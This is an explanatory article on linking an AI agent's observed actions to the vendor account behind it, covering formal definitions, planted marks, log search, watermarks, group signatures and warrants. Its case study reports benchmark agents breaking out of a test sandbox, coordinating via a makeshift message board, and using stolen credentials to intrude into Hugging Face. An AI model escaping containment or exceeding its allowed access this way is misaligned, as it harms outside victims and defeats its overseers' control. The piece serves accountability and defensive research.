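# Agent attribution: linking the observed actions of an AI agent to the account behind it

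## Why an agent's actions do not lead back to an account

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's text turns into actions such as messages, web requests or commands on a computer. Many agents use a model hosted by another company, which records the customer account behind each call to the model. People harmed by an agent instead have the messages they received or logs of traffic to their servers, which usually name no account. Agent attribution is the problem of linking an agent's observed actions to the account responsible for the model calls behind them. *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) posed this as a security problem in its own right.

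Once a hosting company knows the account, it can warn the customer, slow the agent down or cut it off, and police can seek the customer's details through legal process. Chocron and colleagues are concerned with accidents as much as crimes. One of their examples is a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to someone else's service. Whoever deployed it would probably stop it at once if the service's operators could find out whom to tell.

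### The parties and the path of a model call

Chocron and colleagues distinguish five parties. The vendor is the company that hosts the language model and logs the calls to it. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, and the agent is the running combination of model, program and tools. The victim is anyone the agent's actions harm. The authority is a party entitled to ask the vendor for a search on the victim's behalf, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The account is the vendor's customer record for the model calls. It usually belongs to the operator, but an operator may use a stolen account.

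In another of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent's follow-up messages grow more insistent and guilt-laden until recipients experience them as harassment. Suppose one recipient replies and asks for the messages to stop. The agent's program, which runs on a machine the operator controls, receives the reply. It adds the reply to its standing instructions and the conversation so far, then sends everything to the vendor with a key that identifies the account. The vendor runs the model on this input, logs the exchange under that account and returns some text. The program sends the message or uses the tool specified in that text, then waits for more outside content and repeats the process.

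The action leaves from the operator's machine, or from some relay that the operator has chosen, so the recipient sees no sign of the vendor. The recipient has the messages and the times at which they arrived. The vendor has much of the same text, with an account attached, somewhere among the sessions of millions of other accounts. (A session is a group of calls that the vendor records as one run or conversation.)

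All this assumes that a vendor hosts the model. An operator who runs a model on private hardware makes no calls that an outside company could log, and Chocron and colleagues leave that case aside. They argue that many cases remain, because even capable attackers accept dependence on a hosted model in exchange for its abilities. They cite a report by Anthropic that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. The attackers controlled their own infrastructure, but their model calls still went through Anthropic, which recorded them.

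### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to link an agent's actions to an account, even when the two companies involved have skilled security staff and good reason to cooperate. Hugging Face runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents broke out of the test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, and reached the public internet on 8 July. Agents then sought ExploitGym's solutions on Hugging Face. They used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and worked from a hijacked application on Modal,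 a cloud service.

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions starts earlier because it includes their preparations on the hijacked machine. The summary of the company's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July (reprinted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The attack was contained some time between that last action and 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public and listed the intruder's foothold as already removed.

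Few victims will have as good a record of an intrusion as Hugging Face had. By the day it disclosed the intrusion, the company had run its own analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events, reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. While fighting the intrusion, its staff had also retrieved some of the agent's own logs from the hijacked machine. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was at work. But Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. If it was open-weight, there might be no vendor to ask. Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder, recalled in the BBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models* that the company initially had no idea where the attack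 came from, and that the traffic arrived from various IP addresses. Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement but could not name a suspect.

OpenAI had the other half of the information, because the agents were running on its systems and its staff had already seen some of them misbehave. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI did not learn from any of this that Hugging Face was under attack the following weekend. On 17 July, after reading the public disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected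 OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations connected on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual use of OpenAI's internal credentials. The alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own network, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an account on an outside storage platform where agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, it replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion.

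Secondary accounts disagree about the date of the first contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a conference talk by OpenAI and dates the customer inquiry to 16 July. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by the Reuters reporters Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, relies on Wolf and three unnamed people and puts the first conversation on or around 20 July. OpenAI's technical report, the better authority, records both an inquiry on 17 July and the exchange about credentials on 20 July. Only the later exchange concerned agents, which may explain why the accounts differ.

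The hostname suggests that the victim's evidence did point to OpenAI. On 16 July Hugging Face still could not name the model, so either its staff had not yet found the hostname or they could not tell what it meant. Attackers route traffic through machines they have broken into, and OpenAI's package server was such a machine, so an investigator who saw the name could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim.

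There was also no customer account to find, because OpenAI was both vendor and operator. In a case like this, "account" has to mean an internal owner, the team or test run answerable for the model calls. Even then, an action may be hard to trace to one session. Many workloads had shared a single Artifactory credential until OpenAI withdrew it in early July. The agents ran on two models and in separate test runs, and they passed each other tools and passwords through an improvised message board. On 10 July one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials there for the others to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents with different tasks dividing the work among themselves. An action that Hugging Face saw as one step by one intruder could therefore have come from several sessions.

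### Why neither half is enough

Victims usually start with the network address. Chocron and colleagues expect it to lead to a hosting provider at best, since an agent can change addresses and use proxies. In the Hugging Face case, the address would have led first to Modal, whose customer was also a victim. An account on the platform where the harm took place is no more useful, because an operator can discard a fake persona or burner email address and create another. Software that recognises machine-like timing or vocabulary can detect an agent but cannot identify which of a vendor's customers is running it. Courts can compel a vendor to open its records, but investigators must first know which vendor to approach and roughly which session to ask for.

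The vendor has the accounts and often the full text, but does not know that harm occurred. A complaint that some agent did something bad gives it nothing to search for. Even the text of an attack may not single out the attacker. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted models, submitting large volumes of the real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Assuming the providers keep blocked requests, anyone who later searched their logs for the same commands would have found Hugging Face's account.

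Later discoveries support the same conclusion. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found signs that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed only part of that day's activity, the use of a stolen token to look for a biology file. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought that the probing went further, though they saw no sign of a breach. Reuters also cited two sources for a clearer case, involving the software repository RubyGems. OpenAI's employees learned that their AI was responsible only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity. OpenAI was by then deep in a review of its own records, so it had access to the logs but needed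 someone outside the company to identify what to look for.

Chocron and colleagues have changed their explanation of the root cause. The first version of their paper argued that anonymity "is the default state" for agents, because people reveal their identity through registrations, metadata and habits, while an agent uses generic interfaces and reveals nothing by default. The revised paper drops this argument and holds that agents are no more anonymous by nature than people are. It attributes the problem to evidence being split between the outside world and the vendor, and to investigators being too slow when they join the two halves case by case.

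The agents in the Hugging Face case left behind evidence including a staging account, a hostname and logs on a hijacked machine. A human intruder using the same relays might have left about as much. But the agents also left a record that a human would not have, at a company that processed every decision they made. In that respect, an agent on a hosted model is easier to trace than a person, provided that somebody can find the right entry in that record.

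The complaint about slowness is also justified. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. The link to OpenAI came a week after the last recorded action. Ordinary detective work succeeded here without a special method for attribution, but the conditions were favorable. The agents had reused a storage account, both companies had forensic teams investigating, and the vendor was already searching for its own reasons. Someone who receives forty unwanted messages from a customer-retention agent can't count on any of these conditions.

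Attribution can also refer to two other questions. Researchers who build systems of several cooperating agents use "failure attribution" to mean finding the agent and the step that made a joint task fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) examines whether language models can do this from a log of the failed run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point from which every possible continuation fails, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error, judged by what would have happened had the agent acted correctly at that step. All three start with a record of the run, which a victim does not have. The other question is who deserves blame, morally or in law, and finding the account does not answer it. Two weeks after OpenAI had acknowledged its part,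 Schneier was still asking why nobody was charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the case differed from the Morris Worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. A commenter who, like Schneier, did not doubt that the agents were OpenAI's replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the episode looked more like recklessness.

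## A formal statement of the linking problem

Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as identifying the person who deployed an AI agent (the operator) from an observed interaction with it. Their abstract sets a narrower target, the responsible account at the company hosting the model. This target suits a search of that company's log, because the log contains accounts.

### What the published definition leaves in words

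Chocron and colleagues formally describe the agent, the log and the test for a match. Their agent is a loop in which each model call includes the standing instructions and everything that has happened so far. The vendor's log records the input, output, time and account for each call.

The match test relies on marks, which they call canaries, that the authority plants in content the agent will read. A mark could be an invented code word, or a feature of style or layout. Write K for the set of marks planted in one case, and P(x) for the set of recognisable properties that a text x has. The vendor reports a session containing the text x as a match when

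|P(x) ∩ K| ≥ m,

that is, when at least m of the planted marks appear in it. If several sessions pass, the vendor ranks them by score and gives a short list to its abuse reviewers.

Chocron and colleagues describe the linking problem only in words. They have no symbol for the correct answer, so they have no formal definition of a wrong one. They also do not formally require the agent that reads the marks to be the agent that did the harm.

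### Observations, log entries and "no match"

The notation that follows is not theirs, though it keeps their log. Let O be the set of observations that people outside the agent have made of it. Each observation has some content, a time and, where available, a network address and a platform account. Let L be one vendor's log, in which each entry has five parts:

(x, y, t, s, a) = (input, output, time, session, account).

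Let A* be the set of accounts in L used to make the model calls behind the harmful actions in O. Neither record shows A* directly. A solution is a procedure F that tries to recover A* from O and L. It returns either a ranked list of accounts or "no match".

A* usually has one member. It is empty if the agent runs on another vendor's model or on private hardware, or if the supposed agent was a person. The only correct answer is then "no match". This will be common, because an authority that does not know which vendor to ask has to send the same request to several, and most of them will have no matching account. If F could not return "no match", it would always return its best-scoring account, however poor the score, and most of those vendors would name an innocent customer.

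An agent can also have more than one vendor. Chocron and colleagues cite a report that a lone operator used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into Mexican government bodies. In such a case, each vendor could hold part of the record, and both could correctly report an account.

F may compare the observations with outputs as well as inputs. For instance, a victim's copy of a harassing message might match some output y. Keeping inputs and outputs apart helps in the Hugging Face case, where the company's staff submitted the intruder's commands to hosted models for analysis. Those commands were inputs under Hugging Face's account, but a model had produced them as outputs in the intruder's sessions.

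Chocron and colleagues reject watermarks, the statistical patterns that a vendor can build into generated text, because a watermark identifies at best the model, which many accounts share. This objection does not apply to searching the log for the output text itself, since the log records the account for every output. Such a search depends on the operator's program passing the text on more or less unchanged.

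### Three links from the harm to the account

To get from O to an account, an investigator has to establish three things:

1. The agent link: the agent that did the harm is the agent that the authority is now observing.
2. The session link: that agent's content appears in a particular session s.
3. The account link: session s belongs to account a.

The agent link is strongest when the victim can answer the agent directly. For example, a reply to a harassing message goes into the same conversation as the harassment. The link is weaker when the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and leave marked content there, because anything else that reads the page picks up the same marks, including a shopper's assistant or a security researcher's agent. Chocron and colleagues treat a wrong guess about the agent's path as a cause of missed matches, but it can also cause false matches.

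A shared name on a platform is poor evidence that two actions came from the same agent. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that journalists at 404 Media found an exposed backend through which humans could post as any agent. A harmful post under an agent's name could therefore have come from a human.

The session link fails if the content never reaches the model. The operator's program may extract only the prices from a page before calling the model, or a script the model wrote earlier may read the page without calling the model again. The content may also reach a different session from the one where the harmful task began. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party tool to call an outside service. The audit log records B's call but not that A started the task.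 If A and B run under different accounts, a search could find only B's account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pose the same problem because they passed tools and passwords between separate test runs.

The account link is the most reliable, since the vendor records an account with every call. It can still fail inside the vendor's own operations, where a test run may have no customer account. More often, the link will work but lead to an intermediary's account instead of the operator's. Vapi, for example, is a platform on which operators build telephone agents around hosted models such as ChatGPT or Claude. If such a platform makes the model calls under its own account, the vendor can trace them only to the platform, which then has to search its own records for the customer.

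*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes China's national identity system for agents. The system needs only two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal, the legal person behind it. Two are enough because each agent has a secret key and uses it to sign calls to services that require accountability. The signature arrives with the harmful action, so nobody has to find the agent again later and confirm that it is the same one.

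Two government bodies each hold half of the record linking agents to their principals. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities but not which agents they run, while the State Information Center knows which pseudonym goes with each agent but not whose it is. To link an agent to a person, a legal authority has to compel both to disclose their records. The paper by He and colleagues predates the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 and reports no measurements. It also allows services to accept unsigned calls, which cannot be traced this way because the chain starts from a signature.

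The formal statement of the problem requires the chain from an agent's observed actions to end in a definite principal rather than a probabilistic match, so a ranked list of accounts is not enough. The registered principal may still not be the responsible party, since it may be a front for someone else.

### A five-row log

Suppose an agent is downloading an online shop's catalogue so fast that the site slows down. It changes its network address with every request. The company hosting the shop acts as the authority and adds an invented product code, QX-7718, to page 61, which the agent has not yet reached. The server then records two visits to page 61, at 14:03:02 and 14:03:38, and a request for page 62 at 14:03:07. One vendor's log for those minutes looks like this:

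| Row | Time | Session | Account | Input includes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:00 | s1 | Alder | Page 60 | Request for page 61 |
| 2 | 14:03:05 | s1 | Alder | Pages 60 and 61, with QX-7718 | Request for page 62 |
| 3 | 14:03:40 | s2 | Birch | Page 61, with QX-7718 | Comparison of two kettles |
| 4 | 14:04:10 | s3 | Cedar | Another shop's catalogue | Request for that catalogue's next page |
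| 5 | 14:05:20 | s4 | Alder | Draft of a newsletter | Corrected draft |

Here K contains one mark, and m is 1. Rows 2 and 3 contain the code, so sessions s1 and s2 both match, and Alder and Birch tie on this evidence. F should rank Alder first because row 2 has an output asking for page 62 two seconds before the server received that request, while Birch's model was comparing kettles for a shopper. If F requires both the code and the page request to match before it reports an account, it excludes Birch. Row 5 shows that Alder has other business under the same account, which would also stop if the vendor suspended the account and not just the session.

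Now suppose the scraper uses a different vendor, so the log has no rows for Alder. A search for the code finds only Birch, with a perfect match score. Birch's session did contain the page, and the session does belong to Birch. Only the agent link has failed, and the match score doesn't show this. Planting more marks on page 61 would not help, because Birch's assistant would have read them all. The request for page 62 still helps, because no row in the log accounts for it, so a procedure that requires one correctly returns "no match".

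The same false result can arise even if Alder is a customer of this vendor. If Alder's program keeps only the prices from each page, the code never enters row 2, and Birch is again the only match.

### What a solution should guarantee

A good procedure F should return the true account when A* has a member, preferably at the top of the list. It should also name no wrong account, which means returning "no match" when A* is empty. Nobody should be able to make F match an innocent account, even by choosing what other people's agents read.

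The last two differ in whether the innocent customer needs protection from chance or from deliberate framing. Birch matched by chance, but an operator who knew about the marked page could send Birch's assistant there on purpose. A procedure that rarely errs in ordinary traffic might still be easy to fool this way.

Chocron and colleagues define a false-match probability as the chance that at least m of the marks in K appear in ordinary, unmarked content. This covers only part of the problem of bad luck. Birch's assistant read the marked page, so its session falls outside that calculation, and even a probability of zero would not protect Birch.

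### How group signatures secure the same properties

Cryptographers have defined these guarantees exactly for group signatures, which let any member of a group sign a message anonymously while the group's manager can identify the signer afterwards. Chaum and van Heyst introduced the idea, and Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi defined it formally in *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003). Each member has a secret signing key, and anyone can use the group's single public key to check that some member signed a message. The manager uses an opening key to run a procedure called Open, which takes a message and its signature and returns either a member's identity or a failure symbol. Open corresponds to F, the members to accounts, and the failure symbol to "no match".

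For the scheme to be correct, Open must return member i whenever i's key made the signature. Full traceability, the main security condition on tracing, is defined by a game. The adversary gets the opening key, may take over any members it chooses and learn their secret keys, and may ask for other members' signatures on messages of its choice. It wins by producing a valid signature that Open cannot trace (escaping), or one that Open traces to a member it has not taken over and who never signed that message (framing). A scheme is fully traceable if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning.

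The game covers a stolen opening key but not a dishonest manager. Bellare and colleagues point out that such a manager could ignore the procedure and accuse any member. To prevent this, they have the manager publish the name with a proof that anyone can check.

A later model, for groups that people can join over time, treats tracing and framing as separate conditions. *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, by Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, restates both. Traceability means that dishonest members cannot produce a valid signature for which the opening procedure fails to identify a signer and give an acceptable proof. Non-frameability means that the opener and the official who admits members, even if they conspire, cannot produce a signature and an accepted proof naming an honest member who did not sign.

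Sakai and colleagues found that these conditions protect an honest member from false blame but may let a dishonest member forge a proof of having signed somebody else's message. In an anonymous auction, a losing bidder could claim the winning bid. The author of an offending message could persuade or intimidate another member into confessing to it. They showed that the most efficient scheme of the time had this weakness, and modified the scheme to meet a further condition, which they call opening soundness. The straw man in He and colleagues' system poses a related problem. A guarantee against naming the wrong account has to cover accounts whose holders are willing to take the blame.

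Bellare and colleagues' group signatures can offer such guarantees because each one contains the signer's identity, encrypted so that only the opener can read it, and a proof that the encrypted identity is genuine. Anyone checking a message rejects it if the proof fails, so every accepted message carries its signer's identity unless a forger has broken the underlying cryptography. Someone who steals a key can still sign as its owner, much as a thief can run an agent on somebody else's account.

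A recipient's mail program accepts a harassing email from an agent without a group signature, so there is nothing to open, and the investigator has to rely on resemblances between texts. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key produced the message, whereas a planted mark in the log shows only that a model working under some account received a piece of text. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can cause that, and no mathematical assumption protects an innocent account from it. The authority also has to trust the vendor's answer, because Chocron and colleagues' protocol has no counterpart to the manager's checkable proof.

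### A different problem with the same name

In March 2026, two months before Chocron and colleagues first posted their paper, *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) used the name "Agent Attribution Problem" for a different problem. Its problem is to determine whether an agent came up with a post on Moltbook itself or carried out a human's private instructions. For each post p, the paper defines a hidden variable z_p, which is 0 if the agent acted autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that nobody can identify z_p from the public data: the post's text, its timing, the community where it appeared, and the votes and replies it received.

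Zerhoudi and colleagues argue by construction. For any post that an agent wrote autonomously, a human could have privately told an agent to write on that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the result could have been the same post. An observer who cannot see the instructions has the same evidence in both cases. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation, but they reason that if an observer cannot tell even the two extremes apart, no finer classification can succeed.

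This establishes that a post alone is not enough to prove that it was autonomous. Dictation and spontaneity may both be consistent with a post, but one may still be a hundred times more probable, and an observer who knew how operators usually behave could make a reasonable estimate. "Conjecture" is therefore the right word, although the abstract presents the claim as a finding. The claim cannot be tested with the Moltbook data, which do not include the true value of z_p for any post.

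Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception, based on timing. Suppose an unforeseen event happens at time t₀ and an agent posts about it at t₀ + δ, where δ is too short for a human to have written and sent instructions. The post is then more likely to be autonomous. A slow response is inconclusive, since the agent may have been slow. Even a fast response rules out only instructions written after the event. For example, an operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to attack a company whenever it appeared in the news.

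Li is more optimistic and calls the problem "not inherently intractable". Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, which suggests a timer. Li classifies agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, leaving 29.9% unclassified.

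The results do not refute the conjecture, because Li classifies an agent's posting history, not individual posts. The labels are also open to doubt. *Autoreflection* (2026) replies to Li that an agent may post irregularly because somebody mentioned it, the program retried a failed request, or its owner's laptop shut down. Regular posting is better evidence of a timer, but a human may still have dictated what the agent posts when the timer goes off.

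For validation, Li uses a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all agents. This shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, but those owners may not have been dictating the posts.

The account link does not depend on whether z_p is 0 or 1, because in either case the program behind the agent made a model call and the vendor logged that call under an account. Every Moltbook agent profile in Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset includes data about the owner, yet z_p remains unknown, so knowing who owns an agent does not establish whether it acted autonomously. Li also reports that security researchers at Wiz found Moltbook's database unsecured and learned from it that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated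 the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents. These accounts were on Moltbook, not at a model vendor, but linking an agent to an account involves the same kind of lookup.

The conjecture matters once an investigator has the account and wants to know what its holder intended. Finding the company behind the customer-retention agent does not settle whether anybody there ordered the harassment. The vendor can see more than Zerhoudi and colleagues' public observer because the logged inputs include the standing instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that disclosing such instructions would partly resolve their problem, but an operator can also shape an agent through further training, which leaves no instruction in the log. Still, instructions to reduce cancellations that did not mention guilt or persistence would be fair evidence that nobody had planned the harassment.

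## What can be observed, and by whom

The harmed party and the vendor each record part of what an agent does. An investigator can link the two records only through something that appears in both. Both normally include the text that goes into the model, the text that comes out of it, and the timing.

| | Harmed party's record | Vendor's record | On both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text going in | Replies, web pages and server responses sent to the agent | Inputs to the model | Yes, unless the agent's program drops or rewrites it |
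| Text coming out | Messages, commands, page requests, files left behind | Outputs of the model | Yes, unless the program changes it |
| Time | When each item arrived or left | When each model call arrived | Yes, usually seconds apart |
| Network address | The last machine the action passed through | The machine that called the model | Only if the operator uses one machine for both, with no relay |
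| Identity | Platform account, email address, phone number | Customer account, payment data | Only if the operator reused a detail |
| Context | Nothing | Session, standing instructions | No |

A general attribution method can't rely on matching IP addresses or identity details, because these match only when the operator has been careless. An operator who runs an agent from a home connection shows the same IP address to the victim and the vendor, and one who registers a fake persona with their billing email lets an investigator link the persona to the account.

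Outgoing text includes commands as well as messages. When an agent stores files on an outside platform, the model usually has to write a command containing the platform's address and a password. Storage accounts and stolen credentials therefore leave searchable text in the vendor's log. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigators connected their cases through details like these, which they found by hand.

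Timing narrows the part of the log to search, but it rarely identifies a session by itself because a large vendor handles many calls every second.

The victim's record also has to include content. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Similarly, a web server's access log often lists the pages an agent requested but not the words on them. The site's owner can recover the words from a saved copy if the pages haven't changed.

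Operators may keep a third record, a log of every step their agent took. Investigators usually get it only after they have found the operator, who may have edited it by then. Only two of the approaches surveyed in *Auditable Agents* protect records against undetected changes. Such protection need not slow an agent much. In one test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

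### Searching for what the agent wrote

A vendor can search its logged outputs for the message a victim received from the agent. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) develops such a search for a different purpose, telling AI-generated text from human writing.

In their design, the vendor stores every output y₁, …, y_N. An encoder f turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Given a suspect text y′, the vendor computes

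score = maxᵢ [f(y′) · f(yᵢ)] / [|f(y′)| |f(yᵢ)|]

and reports the text as its own if the score exceeds a threshold T. An exact copy scores 1. Lowering T catches heavier rewording but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble a stored output. Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search-engine formula based on shared words, and it worked better than the encoder.

They tested the search on 300-token answers (a token is a word or part of one) that they had reworded with their own paraphrasing model. They set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts triggered a false alarm. BM25 still found 96% to 98% of the most heavily reworded answers, depending on which of three models had written them. The best competing detector for each model found 38% to 56%.

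Those databases held only 3,000 texts each. In a larger test, increasing the database from 1 million to 15 million outputs lowered detection from 98.3% to 97.3% for text based on Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text based on Wikipedia. Short length reduced detection more. When Krishna and colleagues cut paraphrases to a length of 20, the search found fewer than a quarter of them, and detection kept improving with length until around 50 tokens. Many of an agent's messages, and nearly all its page requests, are shorter than that.

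Repeated paraphrasing also makes this kind of search less accurate. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds can cut accuracy by 75%, but adds that nobody knows whether the texts that escaped detection kept their original meaning. This would matter to a scammer, because a message that has lost its meaning no longer works as a scam.

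Detection uses only the highest score, but attribution also depends on which entry produced it, because that entry identifies the account. If thousands of customers have asked for a polite payment reminder, the search may correctly show that the model wrote a given reminder but return the wrong customer's session. Krishna and colleagues did not measure how often the best match was the true source, so their detection rates are upper limits on the rate of correct attribution at the same threshold.

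The victim knows when the message arrived, so unless the agent's program delayed sending it, the vendor can search only the outputs from the preceding minutes. This excludes most outputs that merely resemble the message. Storage and computing time are unlikely to be the obstacle. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs for this purpose would take 5 terabytes a month, and that one search at that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop.

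In the first version of their paper, Chocron and colleagues dismissed the option of asking the vendor directly. They argued that a complaint has to identify something in the vendor's log, and that a planted mark supplies this. The requirement is correct, but a copy of the agent's message or of the victim's reply also meets it, without anyone having to plant a mark.

The revised paper nearly accepts this. It allows any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input to serve as an exact-text mark if it is unique within the period searched. A victim's ordinary reply to the agent would qualify, even if the victim wrote it before anyone thought of tracing the agent. Yet the paper also argues that the signal must originate with the authority, because the authority must be able to describe it and the vendor must be able to search for it. A victim's copy of the agent's own words meets both conditions.

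Planting still helps when the agent's actions contain little text, when many agents send the same text, or when the operator's program rewrites messages before sending them. It also helps when the vendor has deleted the old entries, because an agent that is still active will create a new one when it reads the planted content.

### A warrant that started from prompts

Investigators had used this kind of link before Chocron and colleagues wrote about agents. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, October 2025) reports that Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover officer, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described specific prompts, with all or part of the responses.

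The government included two prompts and their responses in its warrant application. It asked OpenAI for data on whoever had entered the prompts, including names, addresses, payment details and other conversations. OpenAI answered with a spreadsheet. In the notation used earlier, investigators supplied parts of an input x and an output y, and asked for the account a.

In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considered false positives highly unlikely because the request covered only an account that had received specific, lengthy responses. A search for everyone who had looked up a street address would be far less selective, since it could return dinner guests and a taxi driver as well as an arsonist. Pfefferkorn worries more about the legal risk that later requests may be written more loosely and cover many users.

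Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the OpenAI request a reverse search. In a later case described by Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford's law school, the FBI obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok from its developer, xAI. The FBI already knew who the suspect was and could specify the account, so it did not need to trace the prompts back to one.

The OpenAI warrant shows that investigators can base a request on known text and that a vendor will respond. It is weaker evidence that the search works. Pfefferkorn does not say what the spreadsheet contained or whether it led to the suspect's arrest, and asks how well, and how far back, OpenAI can search for a prompt when the warrant specifies no account. OpenAI's policy at the time required a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue".

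The administrator was also a person using a chatbot, and volunteered the prompts. Victims of an agent seldom learn its instructions, but they may have an entire exchange with it. Every message they received is one of the agent's outputs, and every message they sent is part of an input. Ten timestamped turns, in order, should be at least as distinctive as two prompts.

Victims cannot compel a vendor to identify the account behind an agent. Under its law-enforcement policy, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data to US authorities only in response to a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies. A vendor can still act on a victim's report without disclosing any user data.

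### Marks that the vendor adds to the output

Vendors can also make a model's text easier to recognise. In a common form of watermarking, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking subset of the vocabulary at each step, and the vendor nudges the model towards tokens in that subset. Someone with the key can later count how many of a text's tokens fall into their subsets, which will be close to chance for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text. Model fingerprinting instead identifies a model from features such as its responses to chosen questions.

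Chocron and colleagues object that fingerprints, like watermarks, identify only the model. This is true of a watermark whose only message is that a certain model wrote the text, but other watermarks carry a longer message, which could be a customer number.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark that encodes a customer number, written in binary, in the model's text. Before each new token, a key is used to generate a coin flip, 0 or 1, for each bit of the customer number, with a separate set of flips for every candidate token. The model then favours the candidates whose flips match the most bits. To read the number back, the vendor regenerates the flips for the tokens in the text and takes a majority vote on each bit. With 32 bits, the vendor can distinguish about 4.3 billion customers.

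The number does not survive much editing. Gloaguen and colleagues tested texts of 250 to 350 tokens, using settings that changed the model's writing only slightly. When they deleted 10% of the words, or replaced 10% with synonyms, 70.7% of the bits were still correct. This was better than every other scheme tested, but the complete number was almost never right. After another language model paraphrased the text, 50.9% of the bits were correct, which is hardly better than guessing.

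A number that is 70.7% correct isn't very useful for identifying a customer. About 23 of its 32 bits are right, and a random 32-bit number matches at least 23 bits of any given number about 1% of the time. A vendor with a million customers would therefore have around 10,000 whose numbers fit the damaged text as well as the true customer's. Giving more weight to the clearest votes would probably shorten the list. So would a time window, but a vendor that knows the time and still has its log can search for the text directly.

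Gloaguen and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations of these schemes, most of which used only texts known to contain a message. The decoder still returns a number when a text contains no message, and in attribution that number might belong to an innocent customer. A vendor can make "no match" a possible result by accepting a bit only when the vote is statistically significant, or by reserving part of the message for an error check. With k check bits, an unmarked text has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of passing.
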